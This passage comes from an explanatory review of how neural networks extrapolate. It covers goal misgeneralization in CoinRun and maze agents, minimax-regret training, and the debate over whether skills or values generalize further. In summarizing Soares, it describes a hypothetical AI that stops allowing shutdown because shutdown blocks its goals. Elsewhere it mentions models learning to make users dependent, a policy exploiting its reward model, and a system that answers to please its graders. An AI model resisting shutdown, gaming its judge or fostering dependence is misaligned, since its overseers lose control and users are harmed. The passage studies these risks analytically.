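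Compounding error is a plausible cause of the loops. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) points out that a robot that drops an object or knocks something over can put itself in a state that its training data barely cover. If a policy without memory misses a grasp and its response leaves the scene unchanged, it will keep responding the same way. But a loop can also result from ordinary clumsiness in a familiar state, and counts of failure types can't show which cause was responsible.

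For both kinds of failure, the variety of the training data matters more than the amount. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original demonstrations to all of them, success on swapped objects and changed tasks was still at least 34 percentage points below success on unchanged ones. They then trained two policies for a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations each, one with a single layout and the other with four layouts that required different movements for the same instruction. With the target in new positions, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training on matched pairs of layouts together raised this to 35. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

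### Overrated actions in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on recorded behaviour without acting in the world during training. Many methods learn the function Q(s, a) from the earlier steering example, also called a value function, and repeatedly move each of its estimates of future reward towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum is over all actions a′, including ones that nobody tried in s′. For those the network has to extrapolate. Fujimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, regardless of how accurate that estimate is.

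Estimation errors can cause overestimates even when they are too low as often as too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. The update passes this excess back to the previous state, where taking the maximum adds another 1.5. If this happened in every state, with γ = 0.99, the overestimate would settle at about 150. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate. An agent learning offline can't try the action, so it gets no such correction. In the earlier example of a car that had never tried full lock, the network also overestimates systematically, because it extends its estimates in a straight line beyond the data.

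Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps the agent close to the data. It trains a second model to generate actions that are likely in each state given the data, and the agent chooses among such actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared offline methods on several Atari games, using data from a single policy. Existing methods did worse than the policy that collected the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning did better than all the existing methods, and the strongest methods also had stable value estimates.

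Later methods change how the network learns its value estimates. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) adds a penalty that lowers high estimates for actions outside the data. Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov et al., 2021) trains the value function without using estimates for those actions. Both make arbitrary extrapolations less likely to end up in training targets.

Normalizing the value network directly limits the size of the overestimate. If layer normalization rescales the last hidden layer, which has d units, its activations form a vector of length √d for any state and action. The output is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant bias. For given weights, however far an action lies from the data, its estimate can't exceed |w|·√d plus the bias, where |w| is the length of the vector of output weights. This simple bound is related to the theorem on normalized networks described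 earlier.

Even when a designer normalizes the value network, its weights can grow during training, and its bounded estimate for an untried action can exceed its estimate for every recorded one. The designer therefore still needs to keep the agent near recorded actions or find a safe way to test untried ones.

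## How an agent stays competent and pursues the wrong goal

The robot arm had kept its skills and tracked smoothly, but it tracked the wrong object. Langosco and colleagues set out to produce such failures and gave the first demonstrations of them in deep reinforcement learning. They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

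### Coins, keys and chests

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

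An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes. The team estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that the trained agent missed the real one somewhat less often. So the coin influenced the agent, but only a little.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Even a 2% share made the agents go for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. The maze agents needed more variety. The cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the top right-hand corner, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

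Unlike in CoinRun, the intended goal and the proxy goal do not coincide perfectly during training in the keys-and-chests game, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and an agent could do well by collecting all of them. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

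### Shah and colleagues' definition

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reference to reinforcement learning. A model counts as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting,

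- the model is capable of the intended task,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They call their account of capability provisional, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

One of their examples uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about expressions such as j + o − 6, each with exactly two unknown variables. In every dialogue, the computer asks for the two missing values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had told it. Gopher could do the sum, so this was not a capability failure. The ten dialogues fit equally well with the intended goal of asking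 for whatever is missing and with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and they note that such examples give little evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

### Why reward does not settle the matter

In every CoinRun training level, an agent earns the same 10 points by heading right as by heading for the coin, so the reward doesn't favor either policy. Training underspecifies the goal here, just as data points can underspecify a curve. Which policy the network learns depends on which is easier to learn, and partly on chance.

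The test then changes the coin's position, the one feature that separates the two goals, and leaves almost everything else alone. Platforms, gaps and enemies look as they did in training, so the learned responses to them still work. Training gave the network little reason to use the coin's position. Turning the whole picture upside down, by contrast, impairs navigation because it disturbs the inputs the agent needs, and Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent got stuck when tested this way.

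Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since agents otherwise memorise sequences of moves that fail in a new level. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but stops doing so later. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often, as collecting keys is compared with opening chests. Nearly every realistic task meets both conditions, so they show that the failure is possible but are little help in predicting where it will occur.

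The same gap appears when developers can check only some of a system's answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they have no measurements of sunshine. One system might always give its own best estimate, and another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both would get every checkable question right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour guarantees the honest system, even if the feedback is never wrong. They do not prove how likely training is to produce the other one.

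A reward may favour the intended goal, but too weakly for the agent to learn it. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, yet the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training rewarded apples and not shields, but a policy that overvalued shields lost very little reward during training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered enough situations without monsters to learn to switch to apples.

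### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this observation into a theorem and propose a remedy. They treat an environment as a large collection of levels, such as mazes with different walls and cheese positions. V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, that is, the total reward it collects with later rewards discounted. Regret is the shortfall from the best that any policy could do in that level:

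G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

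Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior in 1% of training levels, and that pursuing the proxy in those levels gives a regret of 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then has an average regret of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose that it may stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return. It may then stop at the proxy-seeking policy. If the two goals require different behavior in every level after deployment, that policy's average regret rises to 1. It is 100 times as large because these levels, which were already in the training distribution, are now 100 times as common.

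The first theorem generalises this example. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average training return, is optimal for the proxy goal in use, and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, where the two goals differ, does so in a way that is bad for the intended goal. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable in training, but not that training will find it, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which acceptable policies the network tends to learn.

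The proposed remedy is to minimise the maximum regret. An adversary picks the distribution of levels on which the policy's expected regret is highest, and training searches for the policy that makes this maximum as low as possible. In the example, the adversary would pick only levels where the two goals require different behaviour, and the proxy-seeking policy would have a regret of 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

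The second theorem says that any policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best expected return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore expected regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels. If ε = 0.02 and each failure adds 1 to regret, the policy can fail at most 2% of the time in any level that separates the goals. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best expected return on every distribution must be within ε of the lowest maximum regret.

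The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't see the whole level. Two levels may look the same but require different actions, and then even the best policy has some regret. Training doesn't push the policy's regret in the levels it will meet below the unavoidable regret in the worst case, so the bound loosens by the difference.

The adversary fails badly if it looks for the lowest return instead of the highest regret, though this would be simpler, because it favors unsolvable mazes. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, about 80% of the mazes in its store were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in normal levels. Regret avoids this problem because no policy can get more than zero in an unsolvable maze, so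 the regret there is also zero.

### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, the team built three games in mazes of 13 by 13 squares and varied the share of training levels that separate the goals. The share ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. The last column of the table gives the approximate share the agent needed under ordinary training to pursue the intended goal reliably.

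| Game | Most training levels | Levels that separate the goals | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish in separate places | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well in the usual training levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the other levels, so they had kept their skills. The thresholds are rough and depend on the game. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough to make a large difference.

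Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. The regret-based methods instead store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, can reuse only levels the generator has already produced. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can produce many similar levels from one rare level. In the main experiments, ACCEL could make edits such as moving walls or the mouse's starting point, but these edits could not turn an ordinary level into one where the goals require different behavior.

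When the cheese was in the corner in 99% of training levels, every regret-based method produced an agent that went for the cheese, but ordinary training did not. The regret-based methods selected the rare levels, where the cheese was elsewhere, far more often than the generator supplied them. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share of rare levels above zero, provided it could use the exact regret.

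Longer training is a possible alternative, since it should reduce the tolerance. In the dish game, it helped a little when 0.1% of levels distinguished the goals. When the share was smaller, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

The dish game also gives some evidence about which of the acceptable policies training will find, a question the first theorem leaves open. The agent's input consisted of several layers, each a grid of zeros and ones. One layer marked the position of the cheese, but six identical layers marked the dish. When the team used only one layer for the dish, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few separating levels. Extra dish layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent but made little difference to the regret-based methods.

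### Where regret-based training falls short

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return. The team could compute it exactly in these small mazes, but that is rarely possible in a realistic task. The practical alternative was to use the highest return that any version of the agent had achieved in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Suppose a maze has three chests within reach, but the agent spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, and the maze looks like a level it has already mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility made it more susceptible to these biased estimates.

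Regret-based training also depends on the adversary finding the relevant levels. It gave no protection when the generator never produced one and the edits couldn't create one. When the team allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even if the generator never produced such a level. But someone had to build a simulator in which the cheese could move, and a designer can't list every feature of the world that happened to stay fixed in training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to schedule a user's social life before a pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during one, because its training included no pandemic.

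When the team placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze, they found that even after successful training, some agents did badly at certain positions although they coped with most others. The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. That is easy to ensure for cheese, but designers may well get the reward wrong in situations they have hardly thought about.

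### Does the agent really have a goal?

Perhaps the CoinRun agent has no goal, and "it is trying to reach the end of the level" is only a convenient summary of where it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, such a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model might fit equally well.

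The same behavior can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and a single run is consistent with all three. Some definitions of a goal also give odd results in special cases. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering counts as optimal cheese-seeking.

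Looking inside the system may not help either, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a narrow test, since researchers who look for goals usually examine a network's activity rather than its weights.

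Shah and colleagues already accept much of this, since their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or desire it. But an agent that competently follows the wrong partner loses points whatever we call its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools. The disagreement matters most for prediction, because if a goal is only a summary of past behaviour, we have less reason to expect the agent to pursue it in untested situations.

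Experiments can settle some questions about which goal an agent learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. They also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. So the critic and the part that chose the moves had learned different proxies. This supports the sceptics in one respect, because no single goal described the whole agent. But it also shows that a test can rule out one of two descriptions that fit every earlier observation.

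Consistent choices in new situations are better evidence that an agent pursues a goal than success at one task. For example, one score per object, fitted to the choices Brown and Young's maze agents made between some pairs of objects, predicted most of their choices between other pairs. The scores therefore do more than summarise past behaviour, though they don't show what inside the agents produces the choices.

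Langosco and colleagues' formal test also uses more than the score. It compares goal-seeking with a fixed routine as explanations of a path. They tried it on artificial paths through a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the test gave goal-seeking a probability of 99.99%. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, it gave about 7%. But the test needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and Rajcic and Søgaard's objection applies to these requirements. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments.

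Failures can also be informative once we account for an agent's capabilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent did no better than random actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a rough map of the environment from a language model's internal activity and attributes a substantial fraction of the agent's failures to errors in this map. If an agent heads efficiently for the wrong square because its map is wrong, it is still behaving as if it had a goal.

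The most direct evidence comes from changing something inside the agent and checking whether its behaviour changes as it should if the agent has the supposed goal or plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited internal activity that appeared to contain an agent's plans, which made the agent form worse plans and carry them out. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identified 11 channels, or grids of internal activity, that seemed to track the cheese. By editing them, the researchers could direct the mouse towards a square of their choice. On a normalized measure of how likely the mouse was to take the path to that square, edits to a single channel scored 0.647 on average, and edits to all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

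## Does the form of extrapolation explain why skills carry over and goals do not?

Outside its training data, a network may fall back on an average answer, extend a trend in a straight line, or keep applying a rule it has learned. These forms have different consequences for an agent that uses a skill, such as finding its way through a maze, to pursue a goal, such as reaching the cheese.

### What each form predicts

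A policy that has reverted completely to an average answer no longer responds to walls, so it can't navigate to the cheese, the corner or anywhere else. This is a capability failure, because the policy loses the skill along with the goal.

Linear growth has much the same effect, because it produces extreme motor commands or one move repeated regardless of obstacles. Either form can look like goal pursuit when the task is easy enough. On open ground, a mouse that always moves right will reach the right-hand edge, and only an obstacle would reveal that it isn't steering.

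A skill carries over outside the range where a network learned it only if the network still follows the correct rule there. The equivariant networks in the block-pushing task followed the rule at orientations that were not in their training data.

A skill can also survive because nothing it depends on has left the training range. Let s stand for the features the mouse needs for navigation, such as the walls, and g for the position of the cheese. If the cheese is always at g₀ in training, the data constrain the policy π(s, g) only at g = g₀. Suppose the network never learned to use g. Then

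π(s, g) = π(s, g₀)

for every g, and the mouse moves exactly as it would if the cheese were still in the corner. If it reached the corner in 98% of training mazes, it will head there just as reliably in new mazes of the same kind, and it will get the cheese only when the cheese happens to lie on the way. This is goal misgeneralization, and the navigation involved no extrapolation at all.

So goal misgeneralization seems to require an input that the agent's skill can still handle but that is new in the feature separating the intended goal from the proxy. The skill can carry over either because the input is familiar to it or because the network correctly extends a learned rule. This account is inferred from the work on extrapolation and has not been established. It fits Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, which competently followed the wrong partner but got stuck when they turned the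 image it received upside down. CoinRun also fits, but it is weak support because the experimenters moved the coin and changed almost nothing else.

To test the inference, researchers could identify the internal features that an agent's navigation depends on, perhaps by editing them and watching its path, and then push those features far outside their training range. The inference would be false if the agent still pursued a wrong goal competently and its network contained no rule that holds in the new range. The researchers would have to identify the features before the test, because otherwise anyone could explain a surviving skill by claiming that the input was familiar.

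The condition should be that the separating feature is new or was rare in training, since requiring it to be new is too strong. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents pursued the proxy even when a small share of the training levels separated the two goals. Those levels were too rare to affect the average return much, but they were inside the training support, so the failure involved no extrapolation in the strict sense.

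A network can also revert to an average in one part of its behaviour while the rest stays intact. When Kang, Wallace and colleagues asked a language model unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, it still answered with a letter, but its choice of letter drifted towards the average of its unfamiliar training examples. Something similar might happen in a maze agent if one part of the network estimates where the cheese is and another part steers there. If the estimate reverted to the average training position, the mouse would run skilfully to that spot. That would be the corner if the cheese was always there in training, but if the cheese was in the top left half the time and the top right the other half, it would be the middle of the top wall, where there was never any cheese. This is speculative, because training sets an average for a network's outputs but not necessarily for an internal estimate,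 though an experiment could check it.

### The case that capabilities generalize further

Many AI safety researchers expect the gap between skills and goals to widen as systems become more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an influential version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its designers intended, does not carry over.

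The argument begins with a forecast that some system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering, mostly without being trained for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. The extrapolation results contradict any claim that skills carry over automatically. A transformer that could fit lines for x between 0 and 1 failed between −1 and 0, and robot arms with near-perfect scores failed when the camera moved. But Soares makes a conditional claim about what happens to goals once skills do generalize far. Experiments on fixed networks provide little evidence about whether skills will generalize that far, because a system that reasons at length, runs tests and learns from the results can do more than a single pass through a network.

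Soares then argues that capabilities have an attractor, because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning effectively. In this view, those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, as facts about sharing out apples rest on arithmetic. The extrapolation results modestly support this argument. Varied training data often helped networks find a rule that held outside that data, and helped a robot arm reach targets in new positions. But those rules were narrow, and none of the experiments shows separate skills merging into a general one.

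The central premise is that this attractor leaves the system's goal open. A skilled system can pursue nearly any goal, and nothing pulls it towards the designers' goal as strongly as the world pulls it towards competence. Cases where training underspecifies the goal, as in CoinRun, directly support the first of these two claims.

But training also leaves skills underspecified. McCoy and colleagues' versions of BERT were almost equally good on ordinary sentences but differed widely on sentences where a shortcut fails. Training happens to test skills more often than goals in these games. Each new maze tests the response to walls because the walls are in different places, but if the cheese never moves, training doesn't test the response to cheese. Moving the coin or the cheese in some of the training levels corrected the goal. At least in these games, the asymmetry comes from the training data,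 not from goals being especially fragile.

Soares also expects growing skill to undo the restraints that developers have trained into a system. He imagines a company that trains an AI in simulated games to let its operators shut it down, and also trains it not to assume that bad outcomes are unlikely. He expects the AI to keep avoiding that assumption, because doing so is part of thinking accurately, but to stop allowing shutdown, because being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal. The extrapolation results do not bear on whether skill undoes restraints in this way, because a maze agent can lose a learned habit in an unfamiliar maze but can't work out that the habit is an obstacle.

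His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it produced people who like food and sex for their own sake. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. This shows that a proxy can stop matching what selection favoured, but it is a single case and is weak evidence about how neural networks extrapolate.

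### Errors that the world corrects

Lucius Bushnaq, of the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the asymmetry in more detail in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026). Bushnaq argues that nearly every training task rewards competence, so developers can get the task wrong and still end up with a capable model. If they want a model to memorise weather records but accidentally train it on the Spanish Wikipedia, it will still learn a lot, though little about the weather. Even a model that cheats on a well-guarded test needs skill to do it.

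Training can miss the intended values much more easily than the intended skills. For example, human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A model with exactly the values its developers intended would then pass up some chances to please the raters, so training would favour a model with slightly different values.

Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent fits part of this account, because it did not learn the intended goal even though the reward favoured it. The further claim that training selects against the intended values is about how models are graded on inputs from the training distribution, so extrapolation research neither supports nor contradicts it.

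Bushnaq's other main premise is that the world corrects errors of skill but not errors of value. Suppose a model has wrongly learned to expect logarithms to begin with the digit 2. When it uses a logarithm to design a bridge, the simulation gives absurd results, and the model traces the error and fixes it. Now suppose flawed training has taught a model both to be nice and to make people dependent on it. No simulation fails because of the desire for dependence, and if the model reflects on that desire, it will judge it by the values it already has and may approve of it. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes an earlier version of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that when a belief is wrong, "reality hits back".

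Gray's cellular automata are a small-scale example of reality hitting back, since a wrong answer on the withheld case caused later errors that were often sufficient to teach the network that case. Fixed policies are a counterexample. When a car drifts out of its lane, its camera images are evidence of the mistake, but they only make its next action worse. A robot without memory may miss the same grasp repeatedly. The premise therefore holds for systems that can detect their errors and learn or reason their way out of them, but feedback may not correct a policy that only maps each observation to an action.

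The other half of the premise is that errors of value go uncorrected. Friedl and colleagues give this some support by proving that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system when some answers can't be checked. But people can provide feedback that nature doesn't. For example, a developer who monitors the model's effects on users could notice the dependence and retrain the model.

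### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge, whose essay on amortised optimisation was cited earlier, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a passing remark in a paper on training language models that a reward model, which judges answers, usually generalizes better than the policy that writes them. He gives five reasons to expect this to hold widely.

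Developers can often get a usable reward model, which judges answers, by attaching a single small layer to a large model and training it briefly. Language models also learn about human values from ordinary text, where people often discuss those values. Millidge thinks the models judge ethical situations about as well as people do.

A small layer's judgement can only be as good as the features it receives, though. If those features still describe a new situation correctly, the judgement may carry over, much as the networks that received (sin x, cos x) remained accurate far outside their training range. But Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a reward model's judgements of unfamiliar answers followed the labels of its unfamiliar training examples, which contradicts the idea that a learned judge is robust by default.

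Millidge's point about uncertainty is stronger. An unsure judge can assume the worst and usually do no harm, whereas an agent trying to accomplish something in an uncertain world has to explore, and in the right way. Several results show that designers can build in this caution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues' reward predictor abstained more often on unfamiliar images, and conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates for untried actions. But caution requires some sign that the input is unfamiliar, and a plain ReLU classifier becomes more confident as its inputs grow in magnitude. So the extrapolation results give reason to expect caution only where designers have built it in.

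The best-known of the five reasons is that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof generally takes much less work than finding one, and most people can tell whether they would like to live in a peaceful country without knowing how to make a country peaceful.

This comparison of the work involved assumes that the judge already has the right standard. The extrapolation results don't address the amount of work, but they do bear on whether a learned judge has the right standard in a new setting. The CoinRun agent's critic was a kind of judge, and its estimates tracked the end wall instead of the coin. It is an imperfect test, because the critic had learned to predict reward in the training levels, not to represent anyone's values. Still, it learned a proxy too, even though it had the easier job of judging.

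A judge that is right on average can also fail once a capable system optimises against it, because picking the highest estimate favours overestimates, as it does in offline reinforcement learning. *Value generalisation theory of change* describes an optimising AI as searching the "weird edges" of its goals, where a high-scoring outcome is likely not to be a good one. Millidge accepts this, noting that reward models may have adversarial weaknesses that a policy could find if it is much more powerful than the models and optimises against them without restraint.

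His remaining two reasons come from human life. Adults rarely get into trouble because they mistake a bad situation for a good one; far more often, they can't bring about what they want. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. We can't infer from either observation how an artificial network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. That children know what they want is also weak evidence about alignment, because alignment requires wanting what somebody else intended.

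Soares and Millidge are partly talking about different things here. Millidge argues that a capable model will understand human values. Soares agrees that models will answer moral questions well but considers this almost no evidence that they will act on the answers. A network can contain information about a goal without that information controlling its behavior. Researchers found channels that tracked the cheese in the maze agent, a much simpler network, yet the mouse did not reliably go to the cheese.

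### Supervision and autonomy

Steven Byrnes tries to reconcile the two positions by asking how much a system does on its own. He argues that scientific progress needs people to generate ideas, select those that hold up, and keep building on them. A system that could do all of this without help would keep inventing new technologies and ways of thinking, and its own discoveries would put it in situations that its training never covered. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Experiments and logical consistency would help correct the system's beliefs as this happened, but there is no comparable check on its values.

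Millidge's side has the better case when people supervise each step. People have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. A model that has learned such preferences can apply them to plans beyond anyone's present ability, and it can request human input when it is uncertain.

Byrnes imagines a deity called Ev to show what happens without supervision. Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago to have many descendants. She made them like sugar and novelty and dislike pain, checked that these drives worked well in Africa at the time, and left. She returns to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Byrnes prefers this story to the usual comparison with evolution because Ev, like an AI developer, designs a learning system and its basic drives and then lets it learn.

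Imitation learning has a smaller version of this disagreement. Errors compound when a policy learns only from demonstrations, and DAgger limits this by having the expert label the states the policy reaches. Supervising an AI as it makes discoveries would work similarly, with people saying what they want each time new options appear. The analogy supports Byrnes's emphasis on supervision, but DAgger requires that the expert can judge the new states and that mistakes are recoverable. Neither condition is guaranteed if a system invents things faster than people can understand them.

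Byrnes leans pessimistic because he expects people to build systems without this supervision. He doubts that good motives will survive repeated changes in how a system understands the world, though he considers the question open. In early 2025, he judged that publicly available models could not yet sustain the whole cycle of discovery, and noted that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI systems have since proved several. But mathematics is the easiest case because software can check every step of a proof, and no such checker exists for moral philosophy or for running a company.

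In the comments on the essay, one reader objects that language models receive a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev gave her creations, including case law, philosophy and millions of personal stories. Another argues that goals stated in concepts generalize further than goals tied to sensations such as sweetness. The second argument fits the extrapolation results well, because features that bring new inputs back into a familiar range help networks extrapolate. But it assumes that training ties the system's actions to the right concept. "Cheese" and "top right-hand corner" are both concepts, and a mouse could pursue either one in a new maze.

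### Losing a value and learning the wrong one

Much of this dispute conflates two ways a goal can go wrong. A system may learn the intended value but fail to apply it somewhere new, as a mouse that really seeks cheese might fail to recognise cheese of another colour. Or it may learn the wrong value from the start, as the corner-seeking mouse did. That mouse's goal carried over to the new maze just as its skill did, but it was never the goal the designers intended.

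Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that models may fail to generalize from the values they were taught to situations unlike those in training (quoted in Reece, *Alignment and distrust*, 2026). Bushnaq is mostly concerned with models that learned the wrong values in the first place. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, covers both problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that we can trust a model in situations we can't check only if it behaves well for the right reasons.

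The form of extrapolation can explain why a network loses a value it has learned. If the features that represent the value fade or go out of range, its influence on behaviour may fade too. But extrapolation can't explain why a network learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, because it learned that on the training data. The explanation must be some combination of which goals the data failed to distinguish, which feature was easier to learn, and chance.

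OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports results that look more like loss. The researchers compared the effects of "aligned" and "misaligned" documents in midtraining, a stage between a language model's initial pretraining and its final fine-tuning. The choice of documents affected how aligned the model was on tests close to the training distribution, but the difference shrank as the tests moved further away. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of training gave similar alignment scores.

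This supports the worry that a value taught in one setting may not carry over to another. But both the good and the bad influence faded, which neither Soares's argument nor Millidge's predicts. The fading looks more like a return to a default set by the rest of training, although similar scores don't prove the mechanism is the same. OpenAI presents these as early negative results for this model and remains hopeful about other kinds of midtraining.

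An experimenter can try to tell the two failures apart by changing only the separating feature, starting with small changes. If the cheese is one square from its usual place in an otherwise ordinary maze and the mouse still runs to the corner, the mouse probably never learned to seek cheese. If it follows the cheese over short distances but not longer ones, it learned something about cheese that doesn't extrapolate far enough. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' successfully trained agents had a milder version of this second problem. They went to the cheese in most positions but did badly in a few.

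The remedies differ too. Training on levels where the goals require different behavior can correct a wrong value, if someone thinks to include such levels. If a value fades with distance from the training data, the remedy is broader training, features that stay meaningful in new settings, or people who keep checking the system as it enters those settings.

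## Predicting goals and dispositions from training

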